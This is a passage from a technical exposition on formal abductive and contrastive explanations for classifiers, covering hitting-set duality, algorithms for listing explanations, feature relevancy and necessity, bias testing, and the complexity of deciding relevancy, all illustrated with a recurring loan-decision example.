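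The theorem is much older than explainable AI. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, studied faulty devices whose behaviour contradicts the assumption that every component works. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. The 2020 proof translates explanations into statements about inconsistent formulas and then cites Reiter's result.

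Marques-Silva describes a direct translation, in which the features are the components and a feature "works" if it has the value given in the instance. Suppose someone reports that the bank approved the applicant, who has savings but no income, no guarantor and no clean record. The report contradicts the bank's rule, so something in her file must be wrong. "No income" and "no guarantor" can't both be right, and neither can "no income" and "no clean record". These conflicts are her AXps. The diagnoses are that the income entry is wrong, or that the guarantor and credit entries both are, and these are her CXps. Marques-Silva admits that the translation may look somewhat artificial, but it made decades of diagnosis algorithms available for explanations.

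### Listing all explanations

The deletion algorithm returns only one AXp. One way to find every AXp is to compute all the CXps and then their minimal hitting sets, but there may be too many CXps to compute. The algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues adapted in 2020 instead alternates between proposing a candidate and testing it.

The algorithm proposes a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far, avoiding any set that contains an AXp it has already reported. A solver then tests whether the candidate guarantees the class. If so, the candidate is an AXp, because each of its proper subsets misses some known CXp. If not, the solver returns an input with another class. The features on which that input differs from the instance form a weak CXp, which the algorithm shrinks to a CXp. This CXp must be new, since the candidate hits all the old ones and misses this one. Here is a run for the rejected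 applicant.

| Round | Candidate | Does it guarantee rejection? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | no, as the bank approves (0, 0, 1, 1) | CXp {3, 4} |
| 2 | {3} | no, as the bank approves (1, 1, 0, 0) | CXp {1} |
| 3 | {1, 3} | yes | AXp {1, 3} |
| 4 | {1, 4} | yes | AXp {1, 4} |
| 5 | none left | | |

In the first round, the approved applicant differs from the rejected one on features 2, 3 and 4, and shrinking this set removes savings. The algorithm stops in the fifth round because every set that hits both CXps now contains a reported AXp. No AXp can be missing, since an unreported one would still be a candidate.

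If every candidate hitting set is as small as possible, the first one that is an AXp is also a smallest AXp. Finding smallest hitting sets is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends this method because it is often faster in practice than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

Ignatiev and colleagues report that the number of solver calls needed to compute one CXp grows logarithmically with the number of features, while every known method for computing one AXp needs a linear number in the worst case. CXps can also be listed directly, by finding one, blocking it and searching again. In 2020, nobody knew how to list AXps without also computing CXps.

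### What the 2020 study measured

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on boosted trees, which classify by adding up the scores of many small decision trees. Their models had 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. They listed all the AXps and CXps for every instance in six public datasets. The table gives averages per instance.

| Dataset | AXps | Features per AXp | CXps | Features per CXp | Solver calls | Seconds |
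|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 88 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 27 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (email) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 75 | 2.9 |

The study showed that complete lists were feasible for models of this size, although some cases were much harder than average. One instance in the German credit data took 7,829 calls, and the slowest took 193 seconds. The researchers also had to cut the email data to ten words per message to keep the task manageable.

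CXps were smaller than AXps in all six datasets, and the researchers suggest that users may therefore prefer them. The comparison is not quite fair, because a CXp describes only one possible change with all other features fixed, whereas an AXp covers every input that matches it. A person with 67 CXps also needs a way to choose among them.

### How many explanations there can be

The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In the earlier example, the bank divides 20 features into ten pairs and approves anyone who has both features in at least one pair. An applicant with none of the 20 features has ten CXps, one per pair. To guarantee rejection, an AXp must fix one feature from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose them. With n pairs, this applicant would have n CXps and 2ⁿ AXps. An applicant with all 20 features has ten AXps, one per pair, and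 1,024 CXps.

The numbers of AXps and CXps can both be large. If a bank approves anyone with at least ten of 20 features, then for an applicant with all 20, every set of ten features is an AXp and every set of 11 is a CXp. That makes 184,756 AXps and 167,960 CXps. No algorithm can list them all quickly, because just writing them down takes too long. The alternating algorithm can still stop early and return a partial list in which every explanation is correct.

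### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a given input but classified differently. One way to measure closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. Every witness for a CXp is an adversarial example in this sense, and the size of the smallest CXp is the distance from the instance to the nearest input with another class. For the rejected applicant, this distance is 1.

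Létoffé and colleagues point out that CXps are subset-minimal, so they need not be the nearest adversarial examples. The set {3, 4} is a CXp even though it contains two features and {1} contains only one. The Hamming distance also ignores how far each value moves. A pixel that goes from black to white counts the same as one that darkens slightly, whereas many studies of adversarial images allow only changes too small to see. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) also covers CXps that limit how far values move.

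The link proved useful in another experiment from 2020, in which Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real images of handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network. They listed the first 2,000 CXps for individual images. For a real image of a 6, many CXps consisted of a single pixel, and some of these pixels were at the edge, far from the digit. Fakes sometimes had grey pixels there, but real images rarely did, and the researchers concluded that the classifier relied on this defect.

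They also compared small CXps with the output of SHAP, a popular tool that scores the importance of each feature. Across 100 images, the 100 smallest CXps of each image involved about 60 pixels on average, and 40 per cent of these were also among SHAP's highest-scoring pixels when the same number were taken. On a second task, telling 3s from 5s, the overlap was 60 per cent of about 38 pixels. Random choices among the 784 pixels would overlap by less than 10 per cent, so the two methods pick up some of the same information, but they differ on a large share of the pixels.

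### Facts and foils

The word "contrastive" comes from research on how people explain things. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller argues that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why one thing happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. In Miller's example, a person asks why a program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

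A CXp, as defined so far, contrasts the class c with "anything but c" rather than with a particular foil. One can object that this is not a real contrast. The objection makes no difference in the bank example, where approval is the only alternative to rejection, but it matters when there are three or more classes, as Miller's features for three of the animals illustrate.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
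|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |

Suppose a classifier gives an animal one of these names if it matches a row exactly and labels everything else "unknown". For a fly, each of the five features is a CXp by itself, because changing it can turn the label into "unknown". None of these CXps explains why the animal is not a bee.

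A targeted CXp replaces the condition κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = d, where d is the class the user has in mind. The targeted CXp for why the insect is classified as a fly and not a bee is {stinger, wings}, and for why it is not classified as a beetle, it is {eyes}. To compute a targeted CXp, a program first lets all features vary and uses the solver to find an input of class d. It then restores the features to their original values one by one, keeping each restored only if some input of class d still exists.

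Ignatiev and colleagues note that their duality theorem does not cover targeted CXps. Darwiche and Ji obtain targeted CXps by explaining why the class is not d, instead of why it is the predicted class. This amounts to merging all the classes other than d into one, and the theorem applies to the resulting two-class problem. The matching AXps are the minimal sets of features that rule out d. In the example, lacking a stinger and having two wings each rule out a bee, so the AXps are {stinger} and {wings}. Their only minimal hitting set, {stinger, wings}, is the targeted CXp.

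The user still has to name the foil. People often leave it unstated and expect the listener to infer it from context, which *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) describes as a challenge for AI systems.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) want a contrastive explanation to give more than a list of changes. It should give a reason for the fact and a reason for the foil, in a form that makes them easy to compare. In their example, one rule classifies any bird with a beak pouch as a pelican, and another classifies a bird as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. For a large white pelican with webbed feet, the targeted CXp towards "seagull" is {pouch, size}. But size had nothing to do with the bird being a pelican, and the CXp does not separate what made it a pelican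 from what else a seagull would need. Their framework separates these, with one formula for each reason and a third for what the two reasons have in common. A version that looks for the smallest change returns a smallest CXp when the input is complete and the foil is "not the fact", so CXps are a special case. Providing the extra information is computationally harder, since several versions of the problem are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, while checking a weak CXp is only an NP problem.

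The foil can also be another person. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, describe a job applicant, Bob, who wants to know why a company hired Alice and not him. They argue that separate answers to "why Alice?" and "why not Bob?" leave Bob to work out the difference himself. CXps can partly identify this difference. Suppose the rejected loan applicant compares herself with an approved neighbour, (1, 0, 1, 1). They differ on all four features, but her CXps, {1} and {3, 4}, show that matching the neighbour on feature 1 alone, or on features 3 and 4 together, would have been enough to get her the loan. Her CXps do not explain the neighbour's approval, which has its own AXps, {1, 4} and {3, 4}.

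## What makes a feature relevant, necessary or irrelevant

AXps and CXps are sets of features, but people often ask about one feature at a time. The rejected loan applicant may want to know whether her savings played any part in the decision. Belonging to some weak AXp is not enough to make a feature relevant, because the set of all features is always a weak AXp, so every feature belongs to at least one.

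Huang and colleagues therefore base their definitions on AXps. A feature is relevant to a decision if at least one AXp contains it, necessary if every AXp contains it, and irrelevant if none does. The applicant's AXps are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, so feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and any other feature is irrelevant.

| Feature | AXps that contain it | Weak AXps that contain it (of 6) | Status |
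|---|---|---|---|
| 1 income | {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 6 | necessary |
| 2 savings | none | 3 | irrelevant |
| 3 guarantor | {1, 3} | 4 | relevant |
| 4 clean record | {1, 4} | 4 | relevant |

Every necessary feature is also relevant, because every decision has at least one AXp. If there is only one AXp, the relevant features are exactly the necessary ones. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), {2, 3, 4} is the only AXp, so features 2, 3 and 4 are necessary and feature 1 is irrelevant.

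Necessity can be defined with either AXps or weak AXps. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026), which presents a formal language for asking questions about classifiers, defines a necessary feature as one that belongs to every weak AXp. This is equivalent to belonging to every AXp, because every AXp is a weak AXp and every weak AXp contains an AXp. Using weak AXps to define relevancy, however, can change which features count as relevant, because weak AXps can include superfluous features.

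### A removal test for relevancy

Weak AXps can still be used to identify the relevant features. A feature t is relevant exactly when it belongs to some weak AXp X for which X ∖ {t} is not a weak AXp.

One direction follows from minimality. If t is relevant, some AXp contains it. That AXp is also a weak AXp, and removing t from it leaves a set that is not a weak AXp.

For the other direction, suppose that X is a weak AXp and X ∖ {t} is not. Like every weak AXp, X contains an AXp Z. If Z did not contain t, it would be a subset of X ∖ {t}, and by monotonicity X ∖ {t} would be a weak AXp, contradicting the assumption. So Z contains t, which makes t relevant.

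The set {1, 2, 3} guarantees the rejection. Removing the guarantor leaves {1, 2}, which does not guarantee it, since the bank approves (0, 1, 1, 1). The guarantor is therefore relevant, even though {1, 2, 3} is not itself an AXp. Savings are irrelevant because three weak AXps contain them, and removing savings from these leaves {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, which all still guarantee the rejection.

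The second half of the proof shows slightly more than relevancy. As Huang and colleagues point out, Z could be any AXp inside X, so every AXp inside X must contain t. If X is the full set of features, all AXps lie inside it, and t is necessary. Necessity can therefore be decided with a single test on the full set, whereas relevancy may depend on finding the right X, which makes it hard to decide for many classifiers. The full set would be the wrong choice for the guarantor, because the remaining features, {1, 2, 4}, still guarantee the rejection.

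### The same features occur in contrastive explanations

A feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, derive this from the duality theorem. Suppose an AXp X contains feature t. Since X is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, X ∖ {t} must miss some CXp Y. But X hits Y, so t must belong to Y. The same argument works with AXps and CXps swapped.

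In the loan case, the AXp {1, 3} hits the CXp {3, 4} only through feature 3, the guarantor. The CXps {1} and {3, 4} together contain income, guarantor and clean record. The AXps contain the same three features, and savings appear in none of these sets. So a feature that is in no minimal set guaranteeing a decision is also in no minimal set of features that can be changed to alter it.

Huang and Marques-Silva go further and call the value of an irrelevant feature "absolutely unimportant for either keeping or changing the prediction". This is right about keeping the prediction, since once the features of any AXp are fixed, the bank rejects the applicant for either value of her savings. It is too strong about changing the prediction, because an income would get her the loan only if she kept her savings. Irrelevancy implies that her savings never need to change, but their value can still matter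 once another feature has changed.

### Necessary features and single changes

A feature t is necessary exactly when changing t alone can change the class. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove this in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* by considering all the features other than t. If changing t alone can't change the class, the other features form a weak AXp, so they contain an AXp without t, and t is not necessary. If it can, the other features are not a weak AXp, so they contain no AXp, and every AXp includes t.

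With yes/no features, this means flipping each feature on its own. For the rejected applicant, the four inputs to try are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The bank approves only the first, which changes her income, so income is her only necessary feature.

A feature t is necessary exactly when {t} is a CXp. Marques-Silva calls such a feature AXp-necessary, to distinguish it from a CXp-necessary feature, which belongs to every CXp and is an AXp by itself. One of his classifiers adds 10, 5, 5, 2 and 1 points for five yes/no features and returns class 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The instance has all five features.

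| Threshold | AXps | CXps | AXp-necessary | CXp-necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | 1 | none |
| 10 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | none | 1 |

With the higher threshold, nobody can reach class 1 without feature 1. With the lower one, feature 1 is enough by itself, but features 2 and 3 together can replace it. Huang and Marques-Silva remark that relevancy and necessity could both be defined with CXps instead of AXps. This is true of relevancy, but a feature that appears in every CXp is one that is enough by itself, which is different from being necessary.

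Lack of income is necessary for this applicant's rejection, even though the bank also rejects some people who have an income, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Whether a feature is necessary depends on what happens to the bank's decision about her when only that feature changes.

Changing several necessary features at once may leave the decision unchanged, even if changing any one of them alone would reverse it. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that accepts an input if it has property Z and either both or neither of the properties X and Y, and rejects it otherwise. If an input has all three, each is necessary, and losing any one leads to rejection. If it loses X and Y together, it is still accepted, but the reason changes from "X, Y and Z" to "Z without X or Y". Darwiche and Hirth prove that an input that loses a necessary property but keeps its class has none of the same sufficient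 reasons as before.

Many decisions have no necessary features. An applicant with an income, savings, a guarantor and a clean record would get the loan even if she lost any one of them. All four are relevant to her approval, but none is necessary. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their characterization "bittersweet" because it makes necessity easy to test but also shows that the condition may be too strong to be a good basis for explanations.

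### Irrelevant to a decision, useful to the classifier

Savings are irrelevant to this rejection, but the bank does use them. It approves (1, 1, 0, 0) and rejects (1, 0, 0, 0), which differ only in savings. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. Usefulness is a property of the whole classifier, whereas relevancy and necessity are defined for a single decision.

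A feature is useful exactly when it is necessary for some input. This follows from the single-change test. A feature is also useful exactly when it is relevant for some input, which is more surprising because relevancy is much weaker than necessity.

To see why, suppose that t belongs to an AXp X of some input v. Since X is minimal, some input w agrees with v on X ∖ {t} but has another class. The two inputs must differ on t, because otherwise they would agree on all of X and have the same class. If we change w's value of t to match v's, w then agrees with v on all of X and takes v's class, so changing t alone changes the class of w. For the guarantor in {1, 3}, w can be the approved applicant (0, 0, 1, 1). Without her guarantor, she becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and the bank rejects her.

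The table below shows, for each feature, how many of the 16 possible loan applicants it is necessary, relevant or irrelevant for. The relevant cases include the necessary ones.

| Feature | Necessary | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 income | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 savings | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 guarantor | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 clean record | 8 | 12 | 4 |

All four features are useful, but each is irrelevant to at least a quarter of the decisions. If a feature is irrelevant to every decision, the classifier could do without it, even if the classifier's description mentions it. In Marques-Silva's points system, this is true of the features worth 2 points and 1 point. The other three features always contribute a multiple of 5, and both thresholds are multiples of 5, so 3 extra points are never enough to reach the next threshold.

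Capdevielle and Cifuentes turn usefulness into a score by counting the inputs for which a feature is necessary, as in the first column of the table. They tested the score on decision trees trained on three public datasets of Californian house prices, bicycle rentals and personal income, after sorting numerical values into three to six bins. With six bins, they compared the score's ranking of the features with SHAP's. The two top-three lists shared an average of 3 features for housing, 2.7 for bicycles and 2.85 for income. The top feature was always the same for housing and bicycles, but never for income, where SHAP ranked family relationship first and the usefulness score ranked capital gains first.

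Capdevielle and Cifuentes also found that the score broadly matched what other analysts had reported about these datasets. This is weak support for the score, because those reports describe what predicts house prices or incomes, and a particular tree may rely on other features. The score also depends on how coarsely the values are grouped into bins. With only three bins, average household occupancy rose to second place in the housing data, probably because latitude and longitude had become too coarse to identify wealthy neighbourhoods. The count gives every possible input the same weight, however rare it is in practice.

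### Protected features

In discrimination cases, the question is whether a classifier relied on a protected feature, such as gender, that it should not use. Marques-Silva proposes checking this with relevancy and necessity. A protected feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one explanation of the decision, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. A feature can be relevant without being necessary, and neither property is quite the same as bias in the decision.

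Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every AXp contains at least one protected feature. This also follows from duality, since a decision is biased exactly when the protected features form a weak CXp, and a set is a weak CXp exactly when it shares a feature with every AXp.

The AXps need not all contain the same protected feature. In an example by Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features.

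| Applicant | Decision | AXps | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: good grades, failed exam, male, rich hometown | admit | {grades, gender}, {grades, hometown} | yes |
| Lisa: good grades, passed exam, female, rich hometown | admit | {grades, exam}, {grades, hometown} | no |
| Nancy: good grades, failed exam, female, other hometown | reject | {exam, gender, hometown} | yes |

Bob's case shows why testing protected features one at a time is not enough. Neither his gender nor his hometown is necessary, because the college would still accept him if only one of them were different. But if both were different, he would be in Nancy's position, and the college would reject him.

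Lisa's hometown is relevant to her admission, since it appears in one of her AXps. The decision is still unbiased, because her good grades and passed exam guarantee it whatever her gender and hometown. But the hometown's presence in an AXp means that the college's classifier is biased. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is, and they prove that this holds exactly when some AXp of some decision contains a protected feature. As with usefulness, the reason is that a feature relevant to one decision is necessary for another. For example, the college rejects Nancy but admits Heather, a fictional applicant who differs from her only in having a rich hometown.

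If a single AXp contains no protected feature, an auditor can therefore conclude that the decision was unbiased. If it contains one, the classifier is biased, though this decision may not be. To show that the decision itself was biased, the auditor needs an input that differs from the applicant's only in protected features and that the classifier assigns to a different class.

These tests cover only the features that the classifier receives. A college that deleted gender from its forms but gave weight to membership of an all-male club would pass any test for gender, because gender could not appear in any AXp. The auditor would have to treat club membership as protected too.

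### Many relevant features and no ranking

A feature is either relevant or not, with no degrees in between. Capdevielle and Cifuentes object that many features may be relevant, which makes relevancy too weak to rank them. The earlier bank with ten pairs of features is an extreme case. When it rejects an applicant who has none of the features, every AXp takes one feature from each pair, so all 20 are relevant and none is necessary. The classification doesn't separate them, which is reasonable here because all 20 play the same role in the bank's rule. The classification is less helpful when one relevant feature appears in nearly every AXp and another in only one.

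One remedy is formal feature attribution, described in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which scores each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. For the rejected loan applicant, income gets 100 per cent, the guarantor and the clean record get 50 per cent each, and savings get 0. A necessary feature always gets 100 per cent and an irrelevant one always gets 0, so the measure refines the three categories without contradicting them.

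The same work calls this an unbiased measure of influence, but that claim depends on giving every AXp the same weight. The second bank from earlier approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both income and savings. For an applicant with all three, the AXps are {3} and {1, 2}, so each feature gets 50 per cent, even though only the guarantor is enough to secure the loan on its own.

Relevancy also doesn't show which features appear together in an AXp. The rejected applicant's missing guarantor and her credit record are both relevant, but no AXp contains both, because wherever one is needed to guarantee the rejection, the other is superfluous. Capdevielle and Cifuentes therefore also consider whether a given set of features is contained in a single AXp. For this applicant, {1, 3} is and {3, 4} is not.

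### Counting only the smallest explanations

Another way to shorten the list is to call a feature relevant only if it belongs to an AXp with the fewest possible features. *Complexity of Reasoning with Cardinality Minimality Conditions* (2023) studies this definition for logical abduction in general. The definition also fits *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which looks for the smallest AXps of linear classifiers.

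This version counts only the smallest AXps, so it can only remove features from the list of relevant ones. It removes none for the original bank, where all AXps have two features. At the second bank, the only smallest AXp for the applicant with all three items is {3}, so the guarantor remains relevant but income and savings do not.

Restricting relevancy to smallest AXps shortens the list of relevant features, but the removal test no longer works. Income is now irrelevant, even though {1, 2} guarantees the approval and {2} does not. The match with contrastive explanations also fails. This applicant's CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, since she would have to lose her guarantor and one of the other two items to be rejected. Both have two features, so both are smallest CXps, and together they contain all three features. If necessity also referred only to smallest AXps, the guarantor would count as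 necessary, although she would get the loan without one.

The count also depends on how the bank divides its information into features. Suppose it replaced "has a guarantor" with three yes/no features, for the guarantor's identity, income and signature, and required all three. The AXp {3} would become a set of three features, so {1, 2} would be the smallest AXp. The applicant's income and savings would change from irrelevant to relevant without any change in who gets a loan. Under the usual definition, they are relevant in both cases.

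The versions also differ in the logic needed to define them. An earlier query language, FOIL, can express which inputs a classifier accepts and whether one partial description of an input extends another. Arenas and colleagues show that FOIL can define AXps, but prove that it can't define the smallest ones, even for decision trees. Their language adds a relation that compares the number of features in partial descriptions. Subset-minimality doesn't need this comparison because it depends only on the effect of removing features from a set.

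### Roots in logical abduction

The concepts of relevancy and necessity are older than explainable AI. *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* (2024) credits Eiter and Gottlob's 1995 work with investigating both for hypotheses in classical propositional logic. A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one solution of an abduction problem and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Often only minimal solutions are considered.

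An example in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) has the same structure as the rejected loan application. Six sets of the hypotheses w, c, s and r explain the observation, and two of these sets are minimal, {w, c} and {w, s}. So w is necessary, like income, and c and s are relevant, like the guarantor and the clean record. Although r belongs to three of the six explanations, it is irrelevant, like savings, because it is in neither minimal one.

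In general abduction, a hypothesis can be irrelevant even when solutions need not be minimal. A solution must be consistent, but hypotheses can contradict the background theory or one another, as "the valve is open" and "the valve is shut" do. The set of all hypotheses may therefore not be a solution, and some hypotheses may belong to no solution. *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* treats relevance for arbitrary solutions as a separate problem from relevance for minimal ones. For a classifier's decision, the hypotheses are always consistent, so the full set is always a solution, and a feature can be irrelevant only if explanations must be minimal.

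## How hard it is to decide whether a feature is relevant

A decision can have thousands of AXps, and necessity and relevancy are defined in terms of all of them. But deciding whether a feature t is necessary takes only one test, described earlier, which checks whether the other features guarantee the class.

A feature t is relevant if some set of features containing t guarantees the class but would not do so without t. Deciding whether t is relevant therefore requires a search through the sets that contain it. With m features, there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ such sets, and any of them might show that t is relevant.

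The deletion algorithm doesn't avoid this search, even if it tests t last. The second bank from earlier approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both income and savings. For an applicant with all three, income is relevant because {1, 2} is an AXp. If the algorithm tests income last, it returns {1, 2} when it tries to drop the guarantor first, but {3} when it tries to drop savings first. The result {3} does not show whether income is relevant, because another order might return an AXp that contains income, and there are usually too many orders to try.

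### Necessity is easy even for complex classifiers

Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature is necessary takes polynomial time whenever checking a weak AXp does. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended this to many classifiers for which checking a weak AXp is hard. Their single-change test requires only one run of the classifier for each possible value of t. For a neural network with 20 yes/no inputs, 20 extra runs are enough to find all the necessary features of a decision.

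This method fails for numerical features, which can have infinitely many values. Decision trees are an exception because they compare each number with only a few thresholds, so trying one value from each interval between them is enough. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also give a faster method for trees, which finds all necessary features in time proportional to the number of features plus the number of nodes.

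### Relevancy for different classifiers

How hard it is to decide whether a feature is relevant depends on how hard it is to check a single set of features. If checking takes polynomial time, the problem is in NP, because a suitable set is a short proof that the feature is relevant. If each check needs a call to a solver, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| Classifier | Checking one set | Deciding relevancy |
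|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | polynomial | in NP, exact difficulty open |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| d-DNNF circuit | polynomial | NP-complete |
| DNF classifier | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Random forest or neural network | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

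A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge again. It is free if no path tests the same feature twice, and ordered if all paths also test the features in the same order. A DNF classifier is like the bank's decision set, in which all conditions lead to class 1, but its conditions can also require a feature to be absent.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is at least as hard for random forests as for DNF classifiers, because a random forest can compute the same function as any DNF classifier, and its decisions then have the same AXps. As in the earlier construction for clauses, the forest has one tree for each of the n conditions and n − 1 added trees, but here the added trees always vote 1, so a single true condition is enough for a majority.

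### How relevancy can encode satisfiability

Huang and colleagues showed that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, even though checking whether a set of features is a weak abductive explanation takes only two evaluations. Their proof turns any formula made of clauses into a monotonic classifier.

Take the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b). The classifier has two yes/no features for each variable, such as a⁺ for "a is true" and a⁻ for "a is false", and one extra feature t. It returns 1 in two cases:

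- both features of some variable are 1, for example a⁺ and a⁻;
- t is 1, and every clause contains at least one literal whose feature is 1.

Switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the predicted class from 1 to 0, so the classifier is monotonic. The instance to explain has every feature set to 1 and therefore has class 1.

Each pair, {a⁺, a⁻} and {b⁺, b⁻}, is an AXp. An AXp that contains t can't contain a whole pair, because the pair would guarantee class 1 without t. So its other features never make a variable both true and false. They must also satisfy every clause by themselves, because all the features outside the AXp could be 0. An AXp containing t therefore gives a way to make the formula true. Conversely, any way to make the formula true gives a set of features that guarantees class 1 only when t is added.

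In the example, the AXps that contain t are {t, a⁺, b⁻} and {t, a⁻, b⁺}. If we add the clauses (a ∨ ¬b) and (¬a ∨ b), no choice of values satisfies all four clauses, and t becomes irrelevant. A fast method for deciding relevancy would therefore also give us a fast way to decide satisfiability.

The proof for free binary decision diagrams uses a similar idea. No path can test a feature twice, so the reduction gives each variable a separate copy for every clause in which it occurs. The diagram tests t at the root. One branch checks the clauses, and the other returns 1 exactly when two copies of the same variable contradict each other. An AXp contains t only if the copies it fixes are consistent, because contradictory copies would make t superfluous. Every free binary decision diagram is a d-DNNF circuit, so relevancy is NP-hard for d-DNNF circuits too.

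This construction does not carry over to ordered diagrams, which must use the same order on all paths, because one branch tests the copies clause by clause and the other tests them variable by variable. In 2025, Capdevielle and Cifuentes described the ordered case as open, and no later paper appears to have settled it. Ordyniak and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding one AXp for an ordered diagram takes polynomial time, but this AXp need not contain the feature in question.

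### An algorithm for decision trees

Decision trees are easier because only one path leads to each leaf, so the number of ways to reach another class is at most the number of leaves. Earlier researchers used this to decide relevancy for yes/no features and unordered categories. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended the method to numerical features without increasing its running time.

For each path that ends in another class, the algorithm collects the features on which the instance departs from the path. The AXps are the minimal hitting sets of these collections. In a minimal hitting set, each feature must be the only one that hits some collection, since otherwise it would be superfluous. To decide whether t is relevant, the algorithm therefore does the following:

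1. It picks a collection B that contains t and bans all the other features in B.
2. It checks whether the remaining features still hit every collection. If they do, t is relevant.
3. If they don't, it tries another B. If no B works, t is irrelevant.

For the rejected loan applicant, the tree from earlier gives the collections {1}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Suppose t is the clean record, feature 4. Choosing B = {1, 4} bans income (feature 1), so nothing can hit {1}. But choosing B = {3, 4} bans only the guarantor (feature 3), and the remaining features hit all three collections, so the clean record is relevant. Savings are irrelevant because they appear in no collection.

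The running time is O(|X||T|²), where |X| is the number of features and |T| is the number of nodes in the tree T, because there are at most |T| choices of B and checking each takes O(|X||T|) time. The algorithm can find all the relevant features within the same bound, because these are the features in the collections left after it drops every collection that contains another.

With numerical features, a path may test the same feature more than once, for example age above 25 and then age at most 40. Age belongs to the collection for this path if the instance fails at least one of these tests. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give the example of a tree that recommends films. For a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, the AXps are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, so duration is necessary, and rating and year are relevant. If a tree has more than two classes, the algorithm first merges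 all the classes other than the predicted one.

### Counting explanations and combining features

Even for decision trees, some closely related problems are hard. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the AXps that contain a given feature is #P-complete. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and counting the ways to make a formula true is one of its hardest problems. Formal feature attribution scores a feature by the share of AXps that contain it, so the obvious way to compute the score, counting the AXps, can take too long even for a single tree.

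Deciding whether at least k AXps contain the feature takes time O(k|X|ᵏ⁺²|T|). This is polynomial if k is fixed, but the exponent grows with k, so the method is useful only for small k.

Deciding whether some AXp contains all of several given features is also NP-complete. The algorithm for one feature still works if it picks a separate collection for each given feature and lets only that feature hit it. It quickly finds that no AXp contains both the guarantor and the clean record, because the only collection that contains the guarantor is {3, 4}, and choosing it rules out the clean record.

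The running time is O(|X||T|^(|Y|+1)) for |Y| given features. For a tree with 1,000 nodes and 20 features, the formula gives about 20 million steps for one given feature and 20 trillion for three, ignoring constant factors.

### Guess and refine

For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues use a SAT solver to guide the search. The solver proposes a set P that contains t, and the algorithm evaluates the classifier with all the features outside P at their lowest values and then at their highest. There are three possible outcomes:

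- If the two classes differ, P does not guarantee the class, and neither does any subset of P. Later guesses must include at least one feature that P left out.
- If the two classes agree, but differ once t is also free to vary, then t is relevant and the search stops.
- If they agree even when t is free, t is superfluous in P and in every larger set. Later guesses must leave out at least one of the other features in P.

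Their example is a majority rule. Suppose a third bank approves anyone who has at least two of income (1), savings (2) and a guarantor (3), and ignores the credit record (4). For an applicant with all three and a clean record, the AXps are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The table shows how the algorithm finds that the clean record is irrelevant.

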